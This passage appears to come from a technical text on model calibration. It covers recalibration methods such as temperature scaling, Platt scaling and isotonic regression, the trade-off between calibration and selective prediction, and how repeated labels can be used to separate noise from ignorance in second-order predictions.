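None of these methods can guarantee coverage for each patient, so *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that someone has to test how close they come. A clinic could adapt the approach used for grouping loss. It would record whether each test patient's interval contained the outcome, fit a decision tree to these records on half the data, and measure coverage in the resulting regions on the other half. If coverage is 97 percent in one region and 70 percent in another, the clinic knows not to trust the intervals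 for patients in the second region. Even if coverage is near 90 percent in every region, the tree may have missed a group with poor coverage.

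## Models that are informative but miscalibrated

Model C has the opposite fault to model A. It separates the two types of scan but gives them the wrong probabilities, 0.99 instead of 0.9 and 0.7 instead of 0.1.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.345 |
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0 | 0.184 |
| Grouping loss | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
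| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.274 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Model C has the same AUROC as model B because both give every type P scan a higher number than every type Q scan. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.345. Its calibration loss is the average of the same gaps squared, 0.5 × 0.0081 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.184, and nearly all of it comes from the type Q scans.

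A clinic choosing between models A and C by either ECE or Brier score would choose A. But C is more useful once the clinic has some labelled scans, because the clinic can use them to correct C's two numbers, which turns it into model B. Model A can't be improved this way because it gives every scan the same number, which already matches the frequency.

Two models can tie on one of these scores and still differ in this respect. A model that gave every scan a probability of 0.845 would have the same ECE as model C, and one that gave every scan 0.655 would have the same Brier score. Recalibration would turn both into model A. A clinic can find out which kind of model it has by recalibrating it on some of its labelled scans and computing the Brier score on others. The remaining score is mostly grouping loss and noise, so the clinic can use it to compare models with the same inputs.

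### How recalibration works

The clinic runs the trained model on labelled cases that were not in the training data, fits a function g that turns each prediction into a better calibrated one, and from then on reports g(prediction). Recalibration methods differ mainly in which functions they allow for g.

Temperature scaling has only one adjustable constant, T. For a yes-or-no outcome, it divides the log-odds of the predicted probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), by T and converts the result back to a probability. T is the value that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled cases. A T above 1 moves every prediction toward 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it.

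Temperature scaling can't fully correct model C. The best T is about 3.1, which turns 0.99 into 0.81 and 0.7 into 0.57, and the Brier score falls only to 0.203. A prediction above 0.5 has positive log-odds, which stay positive after division by T, so no temperature can turn 0.7 into 0.1. Platt scaling, an older method with two constants, can also shift the log-odds up or down. For model C, multiplying the log-odds by 1.17 and subtracting 3.19 turns 0.99 into 0.9 and 0.7 into 0.1.

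Isotonic regression assumes only that g never decreases. Suppose four groups of ten scans have predictions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the cast frequencies are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and assigns both groups their combined frequency, 0.35. The new predictions are 0.1, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.7.

Model C needs few labels because it gives only two different predictions. If n labelled scans share a prediction and the true frequency is f, using the observed frequency instead of f adds f(1 − f)/n to the Brier score on average. For model C, this increase is 0.009 with ten scans of each type and 0.0009 with 100, compared with a gain of 0.184.

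Most models give many different predictions, so a flexible recalibration method has few cases at each one. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated four models of German loan applicants with a smooth curve that never decreases. Log loss fell from 0.73 to 0.55 for a logistic regression, but rose from 0.52 to 0.63 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and from 0.52 to 0.75 for the average of the two models. A correction estimated from limited data can make a proper score worse, even though the best possible correction can't. A team with few labels is probably safer using a correction with only one or two constants to estimate.

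### What recalibration keeps and what it cannot add

Recalibrating with a strictly increasing function g keeps the predictions in the same order, so AUROC, which depends only on that order, doesn't change. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that the accuracy of selective prediction at a given acceptance rate doesn't change either. Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing, and the ties it creates can change the AUROC slightly.

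For selective prediction, the adjustment must apply to the confidence score itself. A strictly increasing change to the probability of a cast keeps scans in the same order by that probability, but it can change which scans are most doubtful, because a scan is more doubtful the closer its probability is to 0.5. For example, if recalibration changes one scan's probability from 0.7 to 0.5 and another's from 0.6 to 0.3, the first scan becomes the more doubtful of the two, although it was less doubtful before.

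Recalibration can't reduce grouping loss because g receives only the prediction. Two scans with the same prediction get the same new prediction, however different the images are. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado showed this on simulated data where they knew the true chances. For each of three models, recalibration brought the calibration loss close to zero and left the grouping loss essentially unchanged. Giving a model a second input substantially reduced its grouping loss, while rounding its predictions to a few values increased it.

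### Training that improves calibration and harms selection

Teams can also improve calibration during training, but this changes the model itself and can damage its ranking of cases. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested several such methods on image classifiers, including label smoothing, which softens the training targets; mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels; and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. The study confirmed that all three improved calibration, then measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. These are the results for one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

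| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, right against wrong answers | Error rate averaged over all acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 0.901 | 0.95% |
| Focal loss | 93.9% | 0.907 | 0.99% |
| Mixup | 94.7% | 0.862 | 1.63% |
| Label smoothing | 93.9% | 0.814 | 2.59% |

The last column shows the error rate among accepted images, averaged over settings that range from accepting very few images to accepting all of them. Label smoothing nearly tripled this average, although accuracy hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues attribute the increase to methods that lower confidence on all images, which removes information about which ones are hard.

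The size of the harm depends on the method. On CIFAR-100, focal loss cut the same network's ECE from 0.150 to 0.057 and lowered its AUROC only from 0.849 to 0.846, which is worthwhile for anyone who needs usable probabilities. Zhu and colleagues also report that ECE and AUROC can improve together when training favours flat minima, which are parameter settings where small changes hardly affect the loss.

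In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024), Xia, Laurent and colleagues isolated the effect of label smoothing by training networks from scratch and varying only the smoothing strength, α. With α = 0.1 and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the target for the right class falls from 1 to 0.9001, and the target for every other class rises from 0 to 0.0001. When the researchers allowed an error rate of at most 1 percent among accepted images, the smoothed networks could accept almost none.

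In another test, they mixed 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same kinds of objects and accepted the 10 percent of images with the highest confidence scores.

| α | Errors among accepted photographs | Errors among accepted sketches | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 of 7,940 | 74 of 1,148 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 of 7,422 | 296 of 1,666 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 of 6,808 | 549 of 2,280 | 8.5% |
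| 0.3 | 258 of 6,726 | 647 of 2,362 | 10.0% |

Most of the extra errors came from the sketches, which the networks had not seen in training.

It isn't obvious why smoothing should do this. The smoothed targets keep the true chances in the same order, so a network that learned them exactly would rank its answers just as well. But networks fit some images better than others. Xia and colleagues calculated that, compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds a downward push on the raw score of the network's top answer. With K classes, the size of the push is

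α × (chance that the answer is right) − α/K.

With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, label smoothing's extra downward push on the predicted class's logit is about 0.095 for an answer with a 95 percent chance of being right and about 0.05 for one with a 50 percent chance. If the network starts out equally confident in both, the answer more likely to be wrong ends up with the higher confidence because it is pushed down less.

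The network's raw scores still contain some of the lost information. Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities don't reflect the overall level of the scores. In the smoothed networks, wrong answers tended to have higher top scores than right answers with the same confidence. To use this difference, Xia and colleagues divided the raw scores by a measure of their overall size and ranked answers by the result. This ranking greatly improved selection for the smoothed networks and had little effect on ordinary ones. Recalibrating the confidence alone could not have produced this improvement, because equally confident answers would have stayed tied.

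### Low calibration error and poor selection in intensive care

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found a similar conflict in medical data. Their models predicted which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient had, from health records, chest X-rays or both. The last column below summarises AUROC on the remaining cases as the model defers more of the uncertain ones.

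| Model | ECE | AUROC on all cases | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.014 | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| Records and X-rays | 0.021 | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.020 | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| The same, trained with extra weight on rare conditions | 0.049 | 0.742 | 0.764 |

The model with the lowest ECE was the worst at selection. The extra weight more than doubled the combined model's ECE but raised its selective AUROC from 0.705 to 0.764. The reported spread around each selective score is about 0.1 or more, so the ranking of the models is less certain than it appears from the averages.

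Lechuga López and colleagues blame miscalibration that differs between patients with and without a condition, which the overall ECE does not show. Their uncertainty measure probably matters too. They used entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome is highest at a predicted probability of 0.5. If few patients have a condition, even those at highest risk may get predictions of only 0.3 or 0.4. These predictions are the closest to 0.5, so the model defers those patients first and keeps a large group of low-risk patients who are hard to rank. Extra weight on the rare positive cases can raise the high-risk predictions well above 0.5, so the model keeps those patients. It then overstates their risk, which increases the ECE, but the ranking of all patients hardly changes.

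This also means that a model can have a lower selective AUROC without making more errors. If it makes predictions only for patients who almost certainly don't have the condition, it will rarely be wrong about them, even if it ranks them badly. A hospital would have to decide whether making fewer errors matters more than finding the few patients who are ill.

### Miscalibrated uncertainty that became useful

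Recalibration after training avoids the damage that label smoothing does, because it doesn't change the trained model. Chemists tested it in a 2026 benchmark of models that predict molecular properties. They compared an ensemble with an evidential network, a single network that outputs a second-order prediction. The raw uncertainties of both were systematically miscalibrated. The chemists then tried three recalibration methods, including isotonic regression, that changed the stated uncertainties but not the predicted values.

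On QM9, a standard collection of small molecules, a simple confidence threshold then identified thousands of the evidential network's predictions with low actual errors. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates remained too conservative under the same threshold. On a harder dataset, WS22, the chemists used uncertainty to choose which shapes of the molecule acrolein to add to the training data, since each added shape requires a computationally demanding calculation. Selection with isotonic recalibration reached about the same accuracy as selection with raw uncertainty with 4,546 fewer training points, a reduction of more than 20 percent.

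An adjustment that preserves the ranking of the uncertainties can't improve the choice of a fixed number of candidates. It can change how many candidates exceed a fixed threshold, which probably explains the saving. The raw uncertainties contained useful information, but on the wrong scale for the rule that used them. The experiment covered only one round of selection, so it doesn't show whether the saving would continue over a longer project.

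### Why an average of calibrated models can be miscalibrated

The average of models A and B was informative but miscalibrated, and an ensemble can have the same problem even when its members are equally good. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two models that each predict either 0.25 or 0.75, where the four combinations of predictions are equally common.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Frequency of the event |
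|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. For example, when model 1 predicts 0.25, model 2 agrees half the time. The event never happens when they agree and happens half the time when they disagree, so it happens 25% of the time overall. But the average of the two predictions is miscalibrated, because the event never happens when the average is 0.25 and always happens when it is 0.75.

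The average is too cautious because each model uses evidence that the other lacks. Two independent reasons to expect no event are stronger than one, but the average of 0.25 and 0.25 is still 0.25. Averaging raises the ECE from 0 to 0.125 but improves the Brier score from 0.188 to 0.156, because the average distinguishes three kinds of case where each model distinguishes only two. Recalibrating the average lowers the Brier score further, to 0.125. A team that rejected the ensemble because of its ECE would lose the better predictor.

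### Adjusting noise and ignorance separately

In that example, a single adjustment to the average fixes the miscalibration. One adjustment may not be enough when an ensemble represents noise through its members' own probabilities and ignorance through their disagreement, because it can overestimate one and underestimate the other. According to *JUCAL*, ensembles whose training restrains the networks too strongly usually overestimate noise and underestimate ignorance. Their predictions are then too cautious on familiar inputs, where members agree, and too confident on unfamiliar ones, where members should disagree more. Changing the temperature can't fix both problems, because raising it makes the predictions on familiar inputs even more cautious and lowering it makes those on unfamiliar inputs even more confident.

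The method that gives *JUCAL* its name, short for "joint uncertainty calibration", therefore fits two constants:

1. Divide every member's raw scores by c₁. A value below 1 makes each member more confident and so reduces the estimated noise.
2. Compute the average raw scores of all members, and multiply each member's distance from that average by c₂. A value above 1 increases disagreement and so raises the estimated ignorance.
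3. Convert each member's new scores to probabilities, and average them.
4. Choose the pair of constants that gives the lowest log loss on labelled validation data.

In this invented example, an ensemble has two members, with c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 4. The raw scores are log-odds.

| | Familiar scan | Unfamiliar scan |
|---|---|---|
| Original log-odds | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 |
| Original average probability | 0.88 | 0.84 |
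| Log-odds after step 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 3.75 and 1.25 |
| Log-odds after step 2 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 7.5 and −2.5 |
| New average probability | 0.92 | 0.54 |

The ensemble becomes more confident about the familiar scan and much less confident about the other. Step 2 does not affect the familiar scan because the ensemble members agree on it. A single temperature applied to the averages could not raise confidence in one prediction and lower it in the other. This method can because it also uses the members' disagreement. It can therefore also change the ranking of cases, unlike ordinary recalibration.

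*JUCAL* tests the method on six text-classification tasks, each with all of the training data and with a tenth of it. The ensembles contain 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters each. The table compares five-member ensembles on three of the tasks with all of the training data, calibrated either with one temperature for the averaged prediction or with the two constants. Set size is the average number of labels needed to include the right one 99 percent of the time.

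| Task | Log loss, one temperature | Log loss, two constants | AUROC, one temperature | AUROC, two constants | Set size, one temperature | Set size, two constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetFit | 0.543 | 0.497 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 2.66 | 2.24 |
| News | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The gains range from large to negligible. Among the 50-member ensembles, the two constants gave a lower log loss than a single temperature on ten of the twelve datasets, the same loss on one, and a slightly higher loss on the other.

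The paper also presents the method as a way to save computation, by replacing a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50 models with an adjusted ensemble of five. The results only partly support this. The smaller ensemble had a lower log loss on four of the six full datasets but on only one of the six reduced ones, so the extra models still seem to help when training data are scarce.

The ECE results again differ from the others. Using c₁ alone ranked second overall on the other measures but was among the worst methods on ECE, so a team that chose its method by ECE would have rejected one of the better options.

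These results show that the final probabilities improve, but they don't show that the two components, ignorance and noise, are estimated correctly. In the adjusted 50-member ensembles, estimated ignorance fell on all six tasks when the training data grew tenfold, while estimated noise showed no consistent trend. This is the expected pattern, but the size of each component could still be wrong because the method chooses both constants only by the log loss of the averaged prediction. The experiments also used rather large validation sets, and the method has not yet been extended to chatbots.

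### When a miscalibrated score is dangerous

Model C does harm if a doctor reads its output as a probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the doctor then makes as many errors as with model A, whose constant output of 0.5 at least lets the doctor see that the model is no help. Users of overconfident language models face the same danger when they treat a stated confidence as the probability that the answer is correct.

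A clinic can use model C without converting its scores to probabilities. If its doctors can see only half the patients today, they can start with those scored 0.99. But someone must first have checked on labelled scans that patients with higher scores get casts more often.

Without labelled scans, the clinic might still notice that model C is miscalibrated, because its average prediction is 0.845 while the clinic's records show that only half of all patients need a cast. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call agreement between these two averages "global balance", a much weaker requirement than calibration. A mismatch proves miscalibration but doesn't determine the right correction. The frequencies at 0.99 and 0.7 might be 0.9 and 0.1, in which case recalibration produces model B. They might also both be 0.5, in which case the scores are uninformative and recalibration produces model A. Both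 possibilities fit the records, so the clinic can tell them apart only by finding out what happened to some of the patients in each group.

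## Telling noise from ignorance

When a calibrated model gives a scan a 50 percent chance of needing a cast, the number doesn't show whether a better model could improve on it. Ahdritz and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In one, every such scan is ambiguous and its true chance is 50 percent, so the uncertainty is all noise. In the other, half of the scans show bones that certainly need a cast and half show bones that certainly don't, but the model can't tell them apart, so the uncertainty is all ignorance.

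Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who must decide immediately. But a better model would help only if the outcome is clear-cut rather than a coin flip.

Ordinary test data can't show which of the two worlds the clinic is in. Half the scans lead to a cast in both, so the model is calibrated either way. If no scan occurs twice and nobody can find a feature that separates the scans, the outcomes in both worlds look like a random list of yeses and noes.

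### What a second label shows

Now suppose "needs a cast" is a doctor's judgement of the scan, so the clinic can ask two doctors independently. A scan's true chance, t, is then the share of all doctors who would recommend a cast. The probability that both doctors recommend a cast is t², and the probability that only the first does is t(1 − t). The last column below is for model A, which gives a probability of 0.5 to both type P scans (t = 0.9) and type Q scans (t = 0.1).

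| Who recommends a cast | Coin-flip world | Clear-cut world | Model A's scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doctors | 25% | 50% | 41% |
| Only the first | 25% | 0% | 9% |
| Only the second | 25% | 0% | 9% |
| Neither | 25% | 50% | 41% |

The share of "both" pairs is the average of t², so the calculation used earlier for grouping loss gives the variance of the true chances:

variance of t = share of "both" pairs − (share of "cast" labels)².

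This is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in the coin-flip world and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in the clear-cut world. For model A it is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, which is the model's grouping loss. So for a calibrated model, this kind of ignorance equals the information missing from its predictions.

The pairs also measure the noise. The share of scans where only the first doctor recommends a cast is the average of t(1 − t), which is the irreducible loss. For model A, it is 0.09.

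A large difference takes few labels to detect. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the variance estimate is at most about 0.025, so the clinic could easily distinguish model A's 0.16 from zero. If the true chances were 0.4 and 0.6, the variance would be only 0.01, and the clinic would need about 2,500 pairs for an estimate two standard errors above zero.

The labels in each pair must be independent. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, prove that a model trained on pairs made by copying a single label recovers only the total uncertainty. Copied labels always agree, so the coin-flip world would look the same as the clear-cut one. Two doctors who read each other's notes would cause a smaller error of the same kind, because their extra agreement would count as ignorance on the model's part.

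Many outcomes also happen only once. A clinic can get two doctors' opinions on a broken bone but can observe only one recovery. Ahdritz and colleagues name health outcomes as a case their method can't handle. Second opinions measure disagreement among doctors, not chance in how patients recover. If every doctor recommends the same wrong treatment, the paired opinions show no noise, even if recovery varies by chance.

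Repetition is easier in experimental science, and Foglia and colleagues extend the method to measured quantities and test it on wind-tunnel data. Suppose a model can't distinguish two set-ups whose average results are 4 and 8, and repeated measurements of either have a variance of 1. If the two set-ups are equally common, the total variance is 5, of which 1 is noise and 4 comes from the difference between the set-ups. The covariance between two measurements of the same set-up is also 4, so it measures the model's ignorance separately from the noise.

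### Higher-order calibration

A second-order prediction can express the difference between the two worlds, and Ahdritz and colleagues define when such a prediction is right. Write F for the predicted distribution. A model is higher-order calibrated if, for every F that it gives,

distribution of t among the cases with prediction F = F.

In the coin-flip world, the right prediction puts all its weight on 0.5. In the clear-cut world, it puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1. For model A's scans, it puts half on 0.9 and half on 0.1.

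The definition suggests a way to build such a model from an ordinary one, given a set of scans with several labels each:

1. Group the scans by the ordinary model's prediction.
2. For each scan in a group, compute the fraction of doctors who recommended a cast.
3. Use the list of these fractions as the second-order prediction for every new scan in that group.

With two doctors per scan, the fractions can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so they are crude estimates of the true chances. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of labels per scan.

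Two labels per scan are enough to estimate the mean and variance of the true chances, but not their whole distribution. Suppose that 32 percent of scans have a true chance of 0, 36 percent a chance of 0.5 and 32 percent a chance of 1. The four possible pairs of labels then occur 41, 9, 9 and 41 percent of the time, exactly as for model A. Three labels per scan wouldn't reveal the difference either. With four labels, all four doctors would recommend a cast for about 34 percent of these scans, compared with 33 percent of model A's.

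### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to turn a second-order prediction into two numbers uses entropy, which for an event with probability p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

It is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.693, and zero when p is 0 or 1. The decomposition is

H(average p) = average of H(p) + the remainder.

The left side is the total uncertainty, the average of H(p) is the estimated noise, and the remainder is the estimated ignorance. Information theorists call this remainder the mutual information between the outcome and the true chance. It measures how much, on average, someone would learn about the outcome by finding out the true chance.

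Suppose a prediction gives equal weight to two probabilities for an event, 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is H(0.5) = 0.693 nats. The estimated noise is the average of H(0.9) and H(0.1), which are both 0.325, and the ignorance is the remainder, 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368.

| Second-order prediction | Total | Noise | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
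| 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

This arithmetic can be done on any predicted distribution, even one that corresponds to nothing real. Ahdritz and colleagues' main theorem shows that the resulting estimates match real quantities if the model is higher-order calibrated. The noise estimate then equals the average entropy of the true chances among the cases that receive the same prediction. The ignorance estimate equals the extra log loss from using the average chance for all of those cases instead of each one's own. This is why 0.325 and 0.368 are also the noise and grouping terms in model A's log loss.

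The converse of the theorem also holds. If a model's noise estimates are right on average for every concave measure of uncertainty, including entropy and p(1 − p), the model must be higher-order calibrated.

The choice of measure affects how many labels a tester needs. Two labels per case are enough to estimate the average of p(1 − p), because it depends only on the mean and variance of the chances. Average entropy also depends on the rest of the distribution. In the example with true chances of 0, 0.5 and 1, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.09, the same as for model A, but the average entropy is 0.25, compared with 0.325 for model A.

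### Experiments with repeated labels

Ahdritz and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by at least 50 people. They trained a network on other images with one label each, used half of the relabelled images to build second-order predictions, and tested on the rest. They compared their method with an ensemble and an epinet, a small add-on network that uses random inputs to produce varied predictions.

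| Method | Error in the noise estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.308 | 93.2% |
| Epinet | 0.307 | 90.0% |
| 1 label per image | 0.501 | 91.2% |
| 2 labels per image | 0.307 | 91.2% |
| 5 labels per image | 0.158 | 91.2% |
| 10 labels per image | 0.088 | 91.2% |
| 50 labels per image | 0.026 | 91.2% |

The ensemble classified images best, but its noise estimates were no better than those from two labels per image. The comparison favours the new method because no other method used repeated labels. The size of the errors is also hard to interpret, since Ahdritz and colleagues report an average noise of only 0.17 over all images. The steady improvement with more labels is more convincing.

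The images with the highest share of estimated ignorance were mostly easy for people to recognize but unusual in appearance, such as objects at odd angles or cropped closely. Those with the highest share of noise were mostly blurry or ambiguous. A few of these seemed clear, including one of a cat in a person's arms, but the annotators had disagreed about them.

FER+ contains about 36,000 pictures of faces, each with ten labels for the emotion shown. The error in the noise estimate fell from 0.349 with two labels per image to 0.041 with ten, which is small compared with the average noise of about 0.6. Training a network directly on sets of labels worked less well, with an error of 0.355 at four labels per image, compared with 0.139 for the grouping method.

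*Experts Don't Cheat* builds the second label into the training. The network predicts one annotator's label, then predicts another's after seeing the first. An expert who knows the true chances gains nothing from looking at someone else's answer, so any change in the prediction reveals ignorance. For a calibrated network and a label with predicted probability p, the variance of the true chances is

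p × (probability of the same label after seeing it once − p).

A network that couldn't distinguish type P from type Q would give "cast" a probability of 0.5. After seeing one doctor recommend a cast, it should raise this to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, because the scan is now more likely to be type P. The variance is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, as before. In the coin-flip world, the first doctor's recommendation would not change the probability.

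The variance also limits how far the true chances can be from the prediction. If a calibrated network predicts 0.5 for a group of cases, with an estimated variance of 0.0005, at least 95 percent of them have a true chance between 0.4 and 0.6.

The researchers compared this method with others on CIFAR-10H and on a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the centre of each image. The other methods were trained on the same labels, with each label treated as a separate example. The table shows the average squared gap between the predicted probability of each class and the share of annotators who chose it, next to each method's own estimate of that gap.

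| Method | Estimated gap | Actual gap | Estimated gap, harder version | Actual gap, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, Gaussian-process output layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

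The ensemble's estimate didn't change when its actual error nearly tripled. Even when the average estimate matches the average error, estimates for particular images could still be wrong. But the pair methods also did better on a measure that compared estimates with actual errors within groups of similar estimates. On the original version, their errors by this measure were 0.009 and 0.018, against 0.039 for the ensemble.

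A small navigation task shows why the distinction can matter for safety. A network learned to imitate experts who took shortcuts across a frozen lake and always knew which patch was unsafe. The network could see the patch only half the time. It may give a route low probability because experts choose among many routes, which is harmless noise, or because it doesn't know whether the route is safe. When the patch is hidden, seeing one expert take a route makes it more likely that another expert would take it, because the route must be safe. The researchers rejected routes whose probability rose too much in this way, and the network then went around the lake when it couldn't see the patch.

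### Correct about its ignorance but uninformative

A model can be higher-order calibrated and still be no use for telling patients apart. Suppose it gives "0.9 or 0.1, equally likely" for every scan in the clinic. If half the scans have a true chance of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the model is higher-order calibrated, and its estimates of noise and ignorance are exactly right. But its average prediction is always 0.5, like model A's, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its grouping loss is still 0.16.

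The description is useful because the clinic can learn from it that a better model could cut the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09, which a plain 0.5 doesn't reveal. But the description doesn't identify which patients are type P. Model B is also higher-order calibrated, and a doctor would want it because it separates the two types, putting all its weight on 0.9 for type P scans and on 0.1 for type Q scans.

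The estimates are also averages over all cases with the same prediction. In the example with true chances of 0, 0.5 and 1, a higher-order calibrated model that makes the same prediction for every scan estimates the noise at 0.09, measured by p(1 − p). No single scan has that amount, because the ambiguous ones have 0.25 and the others have none.

### How models produce second-order predictions

Most models that give second-order predictions are trained without repeated labels. Bayesian methods start with a weight on each candidate model before using any data, and these weights are called the prior. They then multiply each weight by the probability that the model gave to the training data and rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

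Suppose the clinic gets a new type of scan and starts with a prior that treats every chance of a cast from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After ten scans, five of which led to a cast, the posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.14. After 1,000 scans with 500 casts, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 0.016. The variance due to ignorance has fallen from 0.019 to 0.0002, and nearly all of the total variance of 0.25 is now noise.

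For a neural network with millions of weights, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Foglia and colleagues describe a trade-off between computation and accuracy among the approximations. Ensembles require a lot of computation because each member is a complete network. Monte Carlo dropout requires less but is less precise. It makes repeated predictions with one network, switching off a different random selection of units each time.

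Evidential networks need only one network and one pass. For a yes-or-no outcome, the network outputs two positive numbers, a and b, that act as counts of cases with and without the event. They define a distribution over the event's probability, which has mean a/(a + b) and narrows as a + b grows. Outputs of 5 and 5 give the same mean as 500 and 500, but a much wider distribution. Researchers train the network on ordinary labels and hope that a + b will reflect how much evidence the training data provide for each prediction.

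### Why single labels don't teach a model its ignorance

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show why that hope fails. The basic training method draws a probability p from the predicted distribution and penalises it with an ordinary score such as the Brier score. If the distribution has mean m and variance v, the average penalty for outcome Y is

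average of (Y − p)² = (Y − m)² + v.

Variance can only add to the penalty, so the network does best by setting the variance to zero. After three casts in ten scans, its best answer is 0.3 with complete certainty, the same as after 300 casts in 1,000 scans.

Evidential networks avoid this with a second penalty, λ times the distance between the predicted distribution and a flat one, so the stated ignorance depends on the developer's choice of λ. Bengs and colleagues simulated 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and measured the spread of the best prediction on a scale from 0, for complete certainty, to about 10, for a flat distribution. The spread was 0 with λ = 0.00001, 4.9 with λ = 0.1, 6.4 with λ = 1 and 8.2 with λ = 10. With λ = 1, a coin that landed heads only 5 percent of the time gave almost the same spread, 6.3, although 1,000 tosses give an estimate of its chance of heads that is more than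 twice as precise as for the fair coin.

In a follow-up paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any other loss could do better. They conclude that there seems to be no second-order counterpart to a strictly proper scoring rule, under which only the honest report is best. Suppose one forecaster is certain that the probability of a cast is 0.5, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Both expect a cast with probability 0.5. If the loss depends only on the report and a single outcome, any given report has the same expected loss for both. A report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, so no loss can make each forecaster do strictly best by stating their own belief.

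Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of suitable data. A model can learn probabilities from single outcomes, but to learn a distribution over probabilities it would need a sample of them, and each input has only one probability. They infer that learning about ignorance requires a Bayesian approach with a prior.

Ahdritz and colleagues agree with the criticism of single labels and propose repeated labels instead. The two forecasters do disagree about pairs of labels, with one expecting two "cast" labels 25 percent of the time and the other 41 percent. An ordinary proper score applied to pairs can therefore reward each for reporting its actual belief.

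This reply works, but it changes what the second-order prediction is about. For Bengs and colleagues it is a belief about the chance for one particular scan, whereas for Ahdritz and colleagues it describes how the true chances vary among all the scans that the model treats alike. The two can differ when data are scarce. Suppose every scan of the new type has a chance of exactly 0.5 and the clinic has seen only ten. A wide posterior is then a sensible belief, but it isn't higher-order calibrated, because the true chances don't vary. Second labels on those scans would reveal the mismatch, but they wouldn't show that the clinic had been wrong to be unsure.

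### Dependence on the prior and the model class

One drawback of a prior is that it partly determines how ignorant the model appears. Suppose the first three scans of a new type all lead to a cast. With the flat prior, the posterior has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.16. With a prior concentrated around 0.5 (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 10), the mean is 0.57 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Three labels are too few to show which prior is better. The choice matters less as data accumulate. After 3,000 scans that all led to a cast, both means would be above 0.99.

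More data doesn't correct a wrong model class. If a network can't distinguish type P from type Q, training it on more examples will only make it more confident in 0.5. All the members of an ensemble with that limitation will agree, so the estimated ignorance will approach zero while the grouping loss stays at 0.16. *Experts Don't Cheat* demonstrates this effect with an artificial task in which the true chance varied rapidly in one region. An ensemble and a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model, both became confident there without fitting the data. An evidential network made the opposite mistake in another region, reporting high uncertainty about predictions that were nearly right.

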